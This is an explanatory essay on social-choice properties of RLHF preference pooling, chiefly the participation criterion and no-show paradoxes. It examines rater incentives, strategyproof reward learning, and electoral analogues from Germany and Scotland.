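If each response has its own score and the developer knows what share of raters prefers each response in every pair, training ranks the responses as the Borda count would, by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of this for Bradley–Terry scores. When the training loss is at its minimum, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual rate of winning, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. Because the Borda count adds up points, it satisfies participation for a single winner, so in this idealised setting a rater who ranks all the responses can't get a better top-scoring response by staying away.

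That guarantee depends on how the developer processes the labels before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these majority labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. The Copeland rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so Moulin's theorem applies to it.

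A constructed example with five responses shows the difference. Four raters have already compared every pair:

- two rank the responses b, a, c, d, e;
- one ranks them a, c, d, e, b;
- one ranks them c, d, e, b, a.

A fifth rater, whose ranking is a, b, c, d, e, decides whether to take part. Under the Copeland rule, a tied contest counts as half a win.

| Labels used for training | Best response without her | Best response with her |
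|---|---|---|
| every individual judgement (Borda) | c, by 11 points to a's 10 | a, by 14 points to c's 13 |
| one majority label per pair (Copeland) | a, with 3 wins to 2.5 each for b and c | b, with 4 wins to a's 3 |

Her ballot moves her favourite, a, into first place when individual labels are used, but out of first place when majority labels are used. The first four raters prefer b to a by three to one but are evenly split between b and each of c, d and e. Her ballot breaks these three ties in b's favour, which makes b the Condorcet winner. The failure comes from replacing individual labels with majority labels, which looks like harmless data cleaning and also doesn't involve filling seats in order.

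Dong and colleagues cite a result that RLHF elects Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. That fits with the Copeland result, since the only label on a pair is also the majority label. But Moulin's theorem assumes that every voter ranks every candidate, so it doesn't directly cover the usual case, in which each rater compares only a few pairs and different raters see different pairs.

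Missing comparisons can also remove the protection that the Borda count gives. Suppose three responses, P, Q and R, each have their own score. Raters have chosen P over R in seven of 11 comparisons, and Q over R in five of eight. P's score is then log(7/4), or 0.56, above R's, and Q's is log(5/3), or 0.51, above R's, so P ranks first. A new rater likes P best and R least, but the developer shows her only Q and R. If she honestly picks Q, its lead over R rises to log(6/3), or 0.69, and Q overtakes P. If she had skipped the question, her favourite would have stayed first.

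The developer's choice of which responses to compare also affects the learned scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others, even if no rater's opinion changes. Language models often produce such near-copies by phrasing the same answer in different ways.

Some methods avoid using a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture contains only that response. Moulin's theorem applies to rules that always choose one winner, so it doesn't show whether a rater can gain by abstaining under Nash learning.

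### Pipelines that choose a set

Some projects do use many people's judgements to choose a set. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) selected principles for a constitution, and Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (*Chain of Alignment*, 2024) selected objectives for a model's behaviour. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a process for choosing statements that represent a population's opinions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) combine several reward models, and Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 2026) choose which language models to place at the top of a public ranking.

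| Source | Ballots | Candidates | Seats | Is the choice sequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | agree, disagree or pass | statements by participants | principles covering 95 ideas | no |
| Konya and colleagues | votes on each objective | objectives refined by experts | as many as pass two thresholds | no |
| *Generative Social Choice* | agreement with statements | existing and newly written statements | k statements | yes, if built greedily |
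| Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues | share of raters preferring each response in a pair | reward functions | a small weighted set | yes |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | comparisons between models | language models | the top k places | yes, in blocks |

None of these five pipelines runs sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén or MES on raters' approvals, so the theorem about sequential rules doesn't apply directly to them, though some make later choices depend on earlier ones. Conitzer and colleagues suggested using committee rules to choose several answers to one question, but that is not yet a working system.

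### Principles chosen by a cut-off

Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to an approval election. Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries left 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that did.

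This formula favours statements that both groups accept. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, while one with 100 and 50 per cent scores 0.5. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 different ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was already using, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Merging similar statements left a constitution of 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023). The team then trained a model on these principles using constitutional AI.

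The choice is not sequential, because a statement's score doesn't depend on which others have already been chosen. If the two groups were fixed, a participant's vote could only help the statements she agrees with relative to those she rejects, much as under AV. But the software forms the groups from the votes, so one more participant can shift the groups' boundary and change every statement's score. The formula also multiplies two averages instead of adding up points, so the proof for scoring rules doesn't apply. A participant might therefore gain by abstaining, but only if her vote would shift the groups, and one person among a thousand could hardly predict that.

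Konya and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed categories such as age, religion and political party. Around 600 members of the public and seven mental health experts worked on objectives for how a chatbot should handle mental health questions. The public's statements went into a first draft, the experts revised it, and about 300 people voted on the result. An objective stayed if more than 75 per cent supported it overall and more than 66 per cent did so in the least supportive category. Each objective is voted on separately, so a supporter who abstains can only make it less likely to pass.

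This pipeline does produce a reward. The experts wrote rules for achieving the objectives and judged whether each rule would help or hurt. A language model scores how well a response follows each rule, and the reward is an average of those scores, weighted by the experts' judgements. The public's votes therefore decide which objectives count but not how much each rule adds to the reward.

A more recent pipeline has no human raters who could change the result by abstaining, although somebody still has to write the constitution that supplies its criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. They kept 89 for their experiments, mainly those on which the candidate responses differed. The initial weights came from rankings by the models they were training.

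### Sets built in stages

Among these pipelines, the reward ensemble of Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues comes closest to a sequential committee rule inside reward-model training. It is a small set of weighted reward functions meant to reproduce disagreement between raters instead of averaging it away. If 70 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, reward functions with 70 per cent of the total weight should score it higher. The error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs of responses. A developer could use the set to show users several answers, or to let them pick the version that suits them.

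This error can be rewritten as a sum over raters. Each rater's judgement on a pair is 1 if she prefers the first response and 0 if she doesn't. For each pair, the squared distances between the ensemble's share and these judgements add up to the number of raters times the squared error, plus a term that doesn't depend on the ensemble. The subtraction argument therefore applies to an exact search if each pair is weighted by its number of raters. A rater who took part would get an ensemble at least as close to her own judgements as the one chosen without her.

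But an exact search is rarely practical. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so they build the set in stages. They train each new model on the error left by the earlier ones, then add it to the mixture with a suitable weight. The resulting sets reproduced raters' disagreements better than the best possible single reward function.

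The exact search and the staged method are related much like PAV and sequential PAV. The exact version protects the rater, but the proof doesn't carry over to the practical version, which picks its members one at a time. That doesn't mean a rater can gain by staying away. The theorem on sequential rules is about approval ballots and requires the first seat to go to the most approved candidate, and the staged method has no obvious equivalent of either. The natural test for harm is to build the ensemble with and without certain raters and compare the results.

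*Generative Social Choice* treats statements as candidates and agreement as approval. It uses a language model to predict how much each participant would agree with any new statement and to write statements that a given group would like. The slate of k statements should satisfy a stronger form of justified representation, in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), gives each statement a size, such as its word count, and limits the slate's total size, so that an opinion takes up space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. For example, with 100 people and a 200-word limit, a 40-word statement would represent 20 people.

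A simple greedy method builds such a slate by finding a statement that appeals to a large enough group, setting that group aside, and repeating the process with everyone else. Later statements depend on who has already been set aside, just as later winners under sequential Phragmén depend on who has already spent money. This makes a no-show paradox plausible. However, the greedy method is not one of the rules that Bullinger and colleagues list, and it produces a summary of opinions rather than a reward model.

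Haghtalab and colleagues study rankings of language models, such as the one on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so the top three are a, b and c, although 40 per cent of users prefer f to all of them. Haghtalab and colleagues call a top k stable if no more than one user in k prefers any single outside model to everything in it. The top three here are not stable, because 40 per cent is more than a third.

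Their method fills the k places in blocks. The first block takes about half of the places and is chosen to satisfy as many users as possible. The next takes about half of the remaining places and is chosen for the users whom the first block served badly, and so on. For 16 places, the blocks would have roughly eight, four, two and one members, with the last place filled at the end. The proof guarantees stability only up to a factor of about 16. For a top ten, this limits the share of users who prefer an outsider to 160 per cent, which rules nothing out. The method did much better in experiments based on LMArena data. Stability doesn't address whether a user could improve the top k by not voting.

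### Proportional shares instead of seats

Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a second population in which every pairwise comparison splits users in the same proportions as in the first. Here 50 per cent of users like a best, 30 per cent b and 20 per cent c, so the top three contain everybody's first choice. A method that uses only the pairwise shares can't distinguish the two populations, although f is the favourite of 40 per cent of users in the first and of nobody in the second.

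The same obstacle limits the proposal in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) to divide a model's responses among groups of raters in proportion to their size. The simplest such rule gives each response a probability equal to the share of raters who like it best. This rule satisfies participation, because a rater who abstains only lowers her favourite's probability. But using the rule requires knowing how many raters rank each response first, and pairwise data don't contain that information.

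Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the data and choose probabilities that suit all of them reasonably well. Their method guarantees each group's favourite a probability of at least a certain fraction of the group's share of the population. It also caps the probability a group can win for its favourite by misreporting its preferences, and the cap rises with the group's size. RLHF without a penalty for drifting guarantees neither. If 50.1 per cent of raters prefer one of two responses, it always gives that response, and a handful of changed judgements can switch it to the other. The proportional method calculates all the probabilities together, so no early choice can distort later ones. Neither guarantee covers abstention, however, and because the method uses only pairwise shares, it doesn't necessarily satisfy participation even though the rule it approximates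 does.

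## Whether raters would act on the incentive

Even if a pooling method rewards raters for withholding feedback, it affects the outcome only if some of them do so. A rater who withholds feedback for gain has to care how the finished model behaves, know the rule and enough of the other ballots, and have a real chance of changing the result. She must also be able to abstain without losing something she values more, such as her pay. Most paid raters probably fail several of these conditions. Organised groups with a stake in a model's behaviour could meet all of them.

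### What paid raters gain and lose

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers could label, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how the model behaves. A rater's own wishes for the model should settle her answer only in the last role. A contractor hired to apply a company's guidelines, for example, is supposed to apply them even if she dislikes them.

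A rater's employer also controls most of what she can gain or lose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who labelled text with a language model's help, paid crowdworkers $12 an hour and accepted only those with approval ratings of 95 per cent or more. A worker who skips items or labels carelessly risks lowering that rating and losing future jobs.

Some employers pay raters directly for accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 raters, hid check questions among the ordinary comparisons, and paid a bonus worth half the base fee to those who answered the checks correctly. Raters who did well on the checks also tended to do well on the rest. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests, asked for a written reason for 28 per cent of judgements, and removed more than 350 raters who failed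 several checks.

Such checks catch careless raters better than strategic ones. The hidden questions in the bonus experiment were pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99 per cent certain of the answer. A rater who wanted to steer the model could answer those correctly and still misreport on the disputed pairs. Requiring written reasons is a bigger obstacle, because the rater would have to invent an argument for each false answer.

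Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a paid rater as weighing her pay against the effort of reading carefully. On each comparison, she either reads carefully and gives her real preference or picks at random. She has no wish to steer the model being trained. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20 per cent in many preference datasets, though such noise can be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

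Employers have no answer key for most comparisons, because two careful raters may prefer different responses. Liu and colleagues therefore propose paying a rater according to how consistent her answers are with one another. They compare each payment scheme with an ideal in which the employer can see the quality of her work directly. Checking four times as many answers cuts the shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter of its original size if pay rises steadily with measured quality, but only to slightly under half if she gets a single bonus for passing a threshold. A rater who always favoured the same political side would do well on a consistency check, so this method also targets laziness rather than strategy.

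### When a model suggests the answer

Many raters now see a model's suggestion before they answer. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this weakens the effect of paying for accuracy. Suppose the suggestion is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she catches a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). If she earns R for each correct answer, extra effort pays off only when the suggestion is wrong, so she works up to the point where

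R × p × q′(e) = c′(e).

In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, her effort is e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must offer R = 5 if the model errs once in ten tasks, and R = 50 if it errs once in a hundred. Yin and colleagues proved that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero.

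Their remedy is to give the rater deliberately wrong suggestions on a small share ρ of tasks and pay her a bonus b for each one she corrects. In the simple case, her effort is then ρb, regardless of the model's accuracy. With 5 per cent planted errors and a bonus of 10, she again chooses an effort of 0.5, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per task. The method needs tasks with a known correct answer, so it suits factual labels better than matters of taste.

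A rater who accepts every suggestion still submits a ballot that counts, but it records the model's suggestions instead of her own opinion.

### Whether raters have settled preferences

A rater can't steer a model towards her preferences if she has none on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to very similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of such pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

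Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges different scores. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. The sample is small and the classification is their own, but these contradictions are hard to explain as strategy, because a rater trying to steer the model should give the same exchange the same score each time. Inattention doesn't fully explain them either, since they persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

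Disagreement between raters is weaker evidence about motives. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 63 per cent for Anthropic's early raters, but honest people with different values would disagree too.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. A developer can therefore change the pooled result far more by choosing whom to exclude than one rater could by not taking part.

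### Skipping an item

In December 2024, the outsourcing company GlobalLogic told contractors who rate answers from Google's Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts far outside their expertise, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area of expertise*. Android Authority reports that the new guideline asks them to rate whatever parts of the prompt they understand. A rater without medical training who skips a cardiology question now breaks the rules, though her employer used to want her to skip it.

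A rater can still pick at random, but that doesn't have the same effect as skipping the comparison. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, which gives A a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, under the Bradley–Terry model. If a fifth of the raters, drawn evenly from both sides, skip the comparison, the lead stays at 0.85. If they pick at random instead, A's share falls to 66 per cent and its lead to 0.66.

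A skipped item looks the same in the data whatever the reason, but the pattern of skips may differ. A rater in doubt skips items that are difficult or outside her field, while a tired one probably skips more towards the end of a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites documented psychological strain in content moderation and safety labelling, though it finds little direct evidence about people who rate preferences. A rater who withholds for gain would skip answers when approving them would hurt her, and she would change which ones she skipped if she learned more about the rule or the other ballots. A developer could test for this by giving that information to a random half of the raters. Doubt and tiredness should affect both halves about equally, so a difference between them would suggest strategy.

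Raters who withhold approvals to get a better result need not be selfish. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who all want to fund the best public projects but have imperfect information about which those are. Even these voters have an incentive to report their information honestly only under very restrictive conditions. One general reason is that a vote matters only when the other votes are nearly tied, and a near-tie can itself be evidence of the candidates' quality. A rater who knows little about medicine may likewise get a better model by leaving the medical questions to doctors.

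### What a rater can know and change

A rater may be unable to know the pooling rule because nobody has chosen it yet. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open dataset of judgements from raters whom two outside vendors hired and managed. The raters consented to having their answers used in training, but anyone can now fit any kind of reward model to those answers. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic also finds raters through outside platforms, which puts another company between the rater and the people who design the training.

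Publishing a dataset lets later raters see how earlier ones answered. An and Du argue that raters become strategic once they understand the rule. They cite a result that a rater can gain by misreporting when training works like a Borda count and raters' choices depend on considerations hidden from the reward model. That result shows that raters can have an incentive to misreport, but not that they have noticed it.

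A rater's chance of changing an election falls quickly as the contest becomes less close. Suppose two candidates compete for a seat and 10,000 other raters each support one of them. One more ballot would break a tie. If each rater is equally likely to support either candidate, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 125. If each has a 52 per cent chance of supporting the leader, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 375,000.

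A rater's comparison can affect a reward model without breaking a tie, because each comparison can shift the weights slightly. A rater is therefore more likely to have some effect than a voter is, but that effect is usually tiny. A rater who contributed 1,000 of the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would have supplied about 0.07 per cent of them. Some raters have more influence. For an early project, Anthropic mainly hired experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and chose the most prolific. A specialist who labels much of the data on a narrow subject could also have a noticeable effect on that subject.

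### How people fill in approval ballots

The closest experiments on voters use plain approval voting. Under that rule, a voter can gain by dropping an approval only if she values some of her approved candidates more than others.

Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, asked 129 students to cast the last ballot in a series of hypothetical elections. In one of them, two of five candidates would win:

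| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the voter | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Votes so far | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If she approves A, B and E, those three tie with C at four votes, and alphabetical order elects A and B, worth 0.15 to her. If she approves only E, then C and E win and she gets 0.25. About 24 per cent of the students in this election found that ballot, while 15 per cent approved all three candidates they valued. Across all the elections, 12 per cent of ballots included every valued candidate and 24 per cent were the best available. Some 56 per cent fitted a simple heuristic, such as approving only the top one or two. (These categories overlap.)

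The results were similar when real money depended on the outcome. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, recruited 104 online workers and paid them bonuses when certain candidates won. Depending on the number of seats, voters approved every candidate of value to them on 9 to 15 per cent of ballots, and cast the best possible ballot 14 to 25 per cent of the time. With three seats, 62 per cent of ballots had three approvals, although the best ballot had two. In the most accurate model, people approve a candidate if its value and its chance of winning together pass a personal threshold. This model predicted 58 to 68 per cent of ballots.

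People in these experiments dropped approvals readily, but they mostly kept their favourites. Free-riding can require dropping a favourite. In the 18-voter example, an {a, c} voter who prefers a would gain by dropping a, but the habit of keeping favourites would lead her to drop c instead. People may therefore drop many approvals without free-riding.

Abstaining to get a better result would be an even stranger choice. Five students in the 2019 experiment approved nobody in one election, but none of the candidates they valued could win it.

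Whether people vote strategically also seems to depend on how hard it is to work out the best ballot. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten et al., 2010) found that people in laboratory elections voted strategically under AV, where the calculation is fairly easy, but sincerely under the single transferable vote. Sequential PAV is probably closer to the single transferable vote in difficulty, because filling each seat changes the scores for the next.

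Real elections give voters more information than most raters have. In the canton of Zurich in 2011, nine registered candidates competed for seven seats in the regional government, and each voter had up to seven votes. *Strategic Voting under Committee Approval* (Lachat, Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2015) reports that voters used an average of 3.96 votes for those candidates. *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016) says that the best ballot in a large election of this kind depends on two candidates, the weakest expected winner and the strongest expected loser. A voter should approve an expected winner only if she prefers him to the strongest loser, and an expected loser only if she prefers him to the weakest winner.

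In a survey of 502 Zurich voters, 69 per cent of decisions about individual candidates matched this advice, but only 6.5 per cent of ballots matched it for all nine. The 69 per cent is weak evidence of calculation, because random choices would match about half the time and because, for 90 per cent of the voters, the recommended ballot was also sincere, meaning that it never left out a candidate whom the voter preferred to one she approved. To follow the advice, voters also had to guess who would finish seventh and eighth. Those two candidates finished 2,328 votes apart in an election with 273,256 voters.

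The unused votes have simpler explanations too. *"Voluntary PR Voting" in the Election of Swiss Regional Governments* notes that the parties nominated few candidates, so anyone who used every vote had to support politicians from other camps. Lachat and colleagues cite evidence that people who know less about the candidates also cast fewer votes. However, a long ballot doesn't necessarily make people give up. Gelauff (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, studied an online platform that has hosted more than 150 local budget votes and found that people spent longer on complex ballots but didn't abandon them more often.

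### Raters with a stake in the result

Strategic behaviour is more likely among people whom a developer consults because the model affects them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group from everyone affected, much as a citizens' assembly does, or letting people elect representatives. People might also delegate their feedback to someone they trust. A delegate who speaks for thousands of people has far more influence than an ordinary rater, and a better reason to study the rule. Members of the public in such consultations can often skip a statement without losing anything.

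Organised groups can also solve part of the information problem because they know how their own members will vote. If a group is large enough, a member can sometimes drop an approval safely under PAV knowing only that. Publishing the rule and the list of candidates would make planning easier.

Ordinary users can withhold feedback freely, and developers have less control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies feedback from anonymous users, for whom contracts, performance tests and hidden check questions are impractical. It uses known differences in quality between models to decide how much weight to give each user's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. It also describes payments that can reward honest answers to subjective questions by comparing different people's reports.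 Small payments of this kind may not sway an activist who cares strongly about the model.

People have tried to sway online ratings and public rankings of AI models, so some raters care about the result and coordinate. Such campaigns usually add favourable votes, which are often dishonest. A group that can recruit more voters or misreport its preferences has little need to keep its own members from voting.

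Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are very many possible responses and the result is a set of scores instead of one winner. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters. The studies of paid raters fit that view, but they provide little evidence about organised groups, which have more to gain.

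### The cost of making honesty the best choice

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters want to steer the finished model. Each of k raters labels a fixed set of n comparisons. Her reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and her honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater labels the comparisons as if she had different weights, but judges the finished model by her real ones. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better expected result by using false weights, whatever the others report.

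Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' average reward, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Under the first method, a single strategic rater can make the finished model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the proof, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares much about.

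Without further assumptions, every strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options that may be almost worthless to everyone. The proof treats training as a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Following one rater can leave the group much worse off than a compromise would. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to her and 0 to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Following any one rater, even one chosen by lot, gives an average value of 0.1, about a tenth of what the compromise would give. In general, with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. For 100 raters that is 1 per cent, though a group whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

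Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming the model can vary each feature independently. Their method estimates every rater's weights and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

The median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five raters give response length the weights −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. The mean is 0.3, so a model that follows the mean writes long responses. If the first rater claims −10 instead of −2, the mean falls to −1.3 and the model writes short responses, as she wanted, but the median stays at 0.5.

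Under some further restrictions, the method is approximately strategyproof. If a rater's comparisons cover the features well, her possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she labels. The model also approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But part of the error bound grows with k/√n, where k is the number of raters, so if the number of raters doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. Independence between features is a strong assumption for language models, since more detailed answers are usually longer.

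*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favourable result for ordinary pooled training in the special case where every rater always picks the response she prefers. A rater's labels then don't show how strong her preference is, and training is strategyproof in the paper's model. When raters' choices are noisy, how often a rater picks a response reflects how strongly she prefers it, so she can gain by exaggerating.

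Kleine Buening and colleagues model misreporting but not abstaining, since every rater labels all her comparisons. In the five-rater example, abstaining wouldn't help the first rater either, because the median would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, further from what she wants. This example doesn't show that abstaining never helps under the full method, which also has to allow for uncertain estimates.

The table compares five types of rater on the four conditions for strategically withholding feedback. The entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured all four conditions for any of these groups.

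| Rater | Cares how the model behaves | Knows the rule and enough ballots | Can change the result | Can abstain at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworker or contractor | perhaps, but her pay depends on other things | rarely | hardly at all | often not |
| Prolific or specialist paid rater | perhaps | rarely | somewhat, on narrow subjects | sometimes |
| Chatbot user | sometimes | rarely | hardly at all | yes |
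| Member of the public consulted on principles | often | perhaps the rule, seldom the ballots | slightly, more in a small panel | usually |
| Organised group or delegate | yes | possibly | yes, if it controls enough votes | usually |

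## What the failure means when every rater is honest

Most raters have neither the motive nor the information to withhold approvals for gain. But even if every rater marks exactly what she approves, a sequential rule that fails participation can do harm by giving a view less representation because more people supported it.

### Participation as a fairness demand

Participation ensures that nobody who understands the rule has a reason to stay away. This incentive matters only if raters care about the outcome and can predict the other ballots. Participation is also a demand of fairness, because an honest ballot should never work against the person who cast it. That demand applies even if nobody notices the reversal, since the rater has still lost a winner.

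This complaint differs from that of a voter who was outvoted. In the 18-voter profile, an {a, c} voter's own ballot causes c to lose its seat. When AV leaves the four supporters of d without a seat in the nine-voter profile, their approvals have still counted for d.

Complexity also matters differently under the two readings. The hardness results of Bullinger and colleagues may deter a strategic voter, but they don't protect an honest one, who can't tell whether her ballot will help or hurt her.

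The importance of the demand depends on the rater's role. A member of the public consulted on a chatbot's principles has a personal claim to be heard that a contractor applying a company's guidelines lacks. But the developer still wants the contractor's judgements as evidence, and a procedure that can drop an answer because an additional competent person endorsed it uses that evidence badly.

### Negative vote weight in Germany

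German law uses the term "negative vote weight" for votes that hurt the party they support. Germans cast one vote for a constituency candidate and a second for a party. In 2005 the second votes determined how many seats each party earned nationally, and a further calculation divided each party's total among its state lists. A party that had won more constituencies in a state than its share of seats there kept the extra seats, known as overhang seats.

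In *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing for the German parliament, Lübbert (2009) explains how this could make a party lose a seat by gaining votes. Suppose a party earns ten seats nationally and has won five constituencies in state X and none in state Y. If X's share of the ten is four and Y's is six, the party keeps its five constituency seats in X and gets six list seats in Y, for a total of 11. Now suppose it gains enough votes in X to raise X's share to five, but not enough to earn an eleventh seat nationally. The party still has five seats in X but gets only five in Y, for a total of ten.

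Usually nobody could foresee this. In September 2005, however, a candidate's death delayed the vote in one Dresden constituency by two weeks, so every other result was public before people there voted. According to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008), the conservative CDU realised that it could lose a seat if it won well over 41,000 second votes there. It had won about 50,000 in 2002. CDU supporters therefore heard appeals to give their second votes to other parties. The party won the constituency, received 38,208 second votes and gained the extra seat. It would have lost that seat if it had received another 3,387 second votes.

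The constitutional objection applied even without strategic campaigning like that in Dresden. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act ...* (2008), a summary of the ruling, gives equality as a central ground, which requires that every vote be able to help the party that receives it. The judges also found a breach of the principle of direct elections, because voters couldn't tell whether they were helping their party's candidates or defeating them. In one of their examples, from Hamburg, where voters had no early results to exploit, the Social Democrats could have claimed one more seat with roughly 19,500 fewer second votes.

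The court found that the government's interest in fair shares for the states did not justify the effect, because parliament could combine proportional representation with constituency candidates in other ways. The judges let the sitting parliament stand and gave it until June 2011 to change the law.

The replacement law failed too. It based each state's number of seats on turnout, so extra voters for one party could bring their state another seat that went to a rival. The judges rejected the defence that nobody could predict such cases or do much to influence them (Federal Constitutional Court, *New procedure for allocating delegates’ seats in the German Bundestag unconstitutional*, 2012). They would tolerate the effect only in "rare, unavoidable exceptional cases", and they pointed out that parliament could base each state's seats on its population or eligible voters instead of turnout.

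The same remedy partly works for MES, whose starting budgets depend on how many people vote. If the organisers set each budget at k divided by the number of people they invited, c loses in the earlier 51-voter example whether or not the last voter takes part, so that voter no longer gains by staying away. The reversal in the 18-voter profile remains, because it comes from the order in which candidates win seats.

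In a later five-to-three ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the 2020 election law, under which a party could lose an overhang seat by gaining votes. According to the court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023), an ordinary seat would replace the lost one, so the party's total would not fall. Likewise, the participation criterion is violated only if fewer approved candidates win, regardless of which ones.

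### How often reversals occur in real elections

The largest count comes from Scotland, where local councils use the single transferable vote. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) covers 1,079 elections, of which 1,049 filled more than one seat. Most had three or four seats, and the median electorate was 4,790 voters. McCune and Graham-Squire searched the complete ballots for four kinds of perverse result, including one in which a candidate would lose a seat after moving up some ballots, and found at least one kind in 62 elections.

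Thirty-nine elections, or 3.6 per cent, contained a no-show paradox. An election counted if it had a set of ballots that all ranked a losing candidate above a winner, and removing those ballots would have replaced that winner with that loser and changed nothing else.

In one Shetland ward with four seats, a single ballot changed who won the last seat. Under this version of the rule, a candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to the next choices on those ballots. Campbell had exactly the quota of 299 first preferences and won a seat at once. Westlake later beat Valente for the last seat by 271.12 votes to 268.35. One of Campbell's voters had ranked Valente second and Westlake fifth. Without that ballot, Campbell would have needed votes from another winner's surplus to reach the quota, and would then have had a surplus to pass on. Campbell would still have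 won a seat, but Valente would have beaten Westlake by 270.34 to 270.22.

In other cases more voters had to stay away, such as 93 in a ward in Fife and 151 in a single-seat election in Perth. The 3.6 per cent is therefore the share of elections in which some group would have done better by staying away, not an individual voter's risk. It may also be slightly low, because no search program is certain to find every such group.

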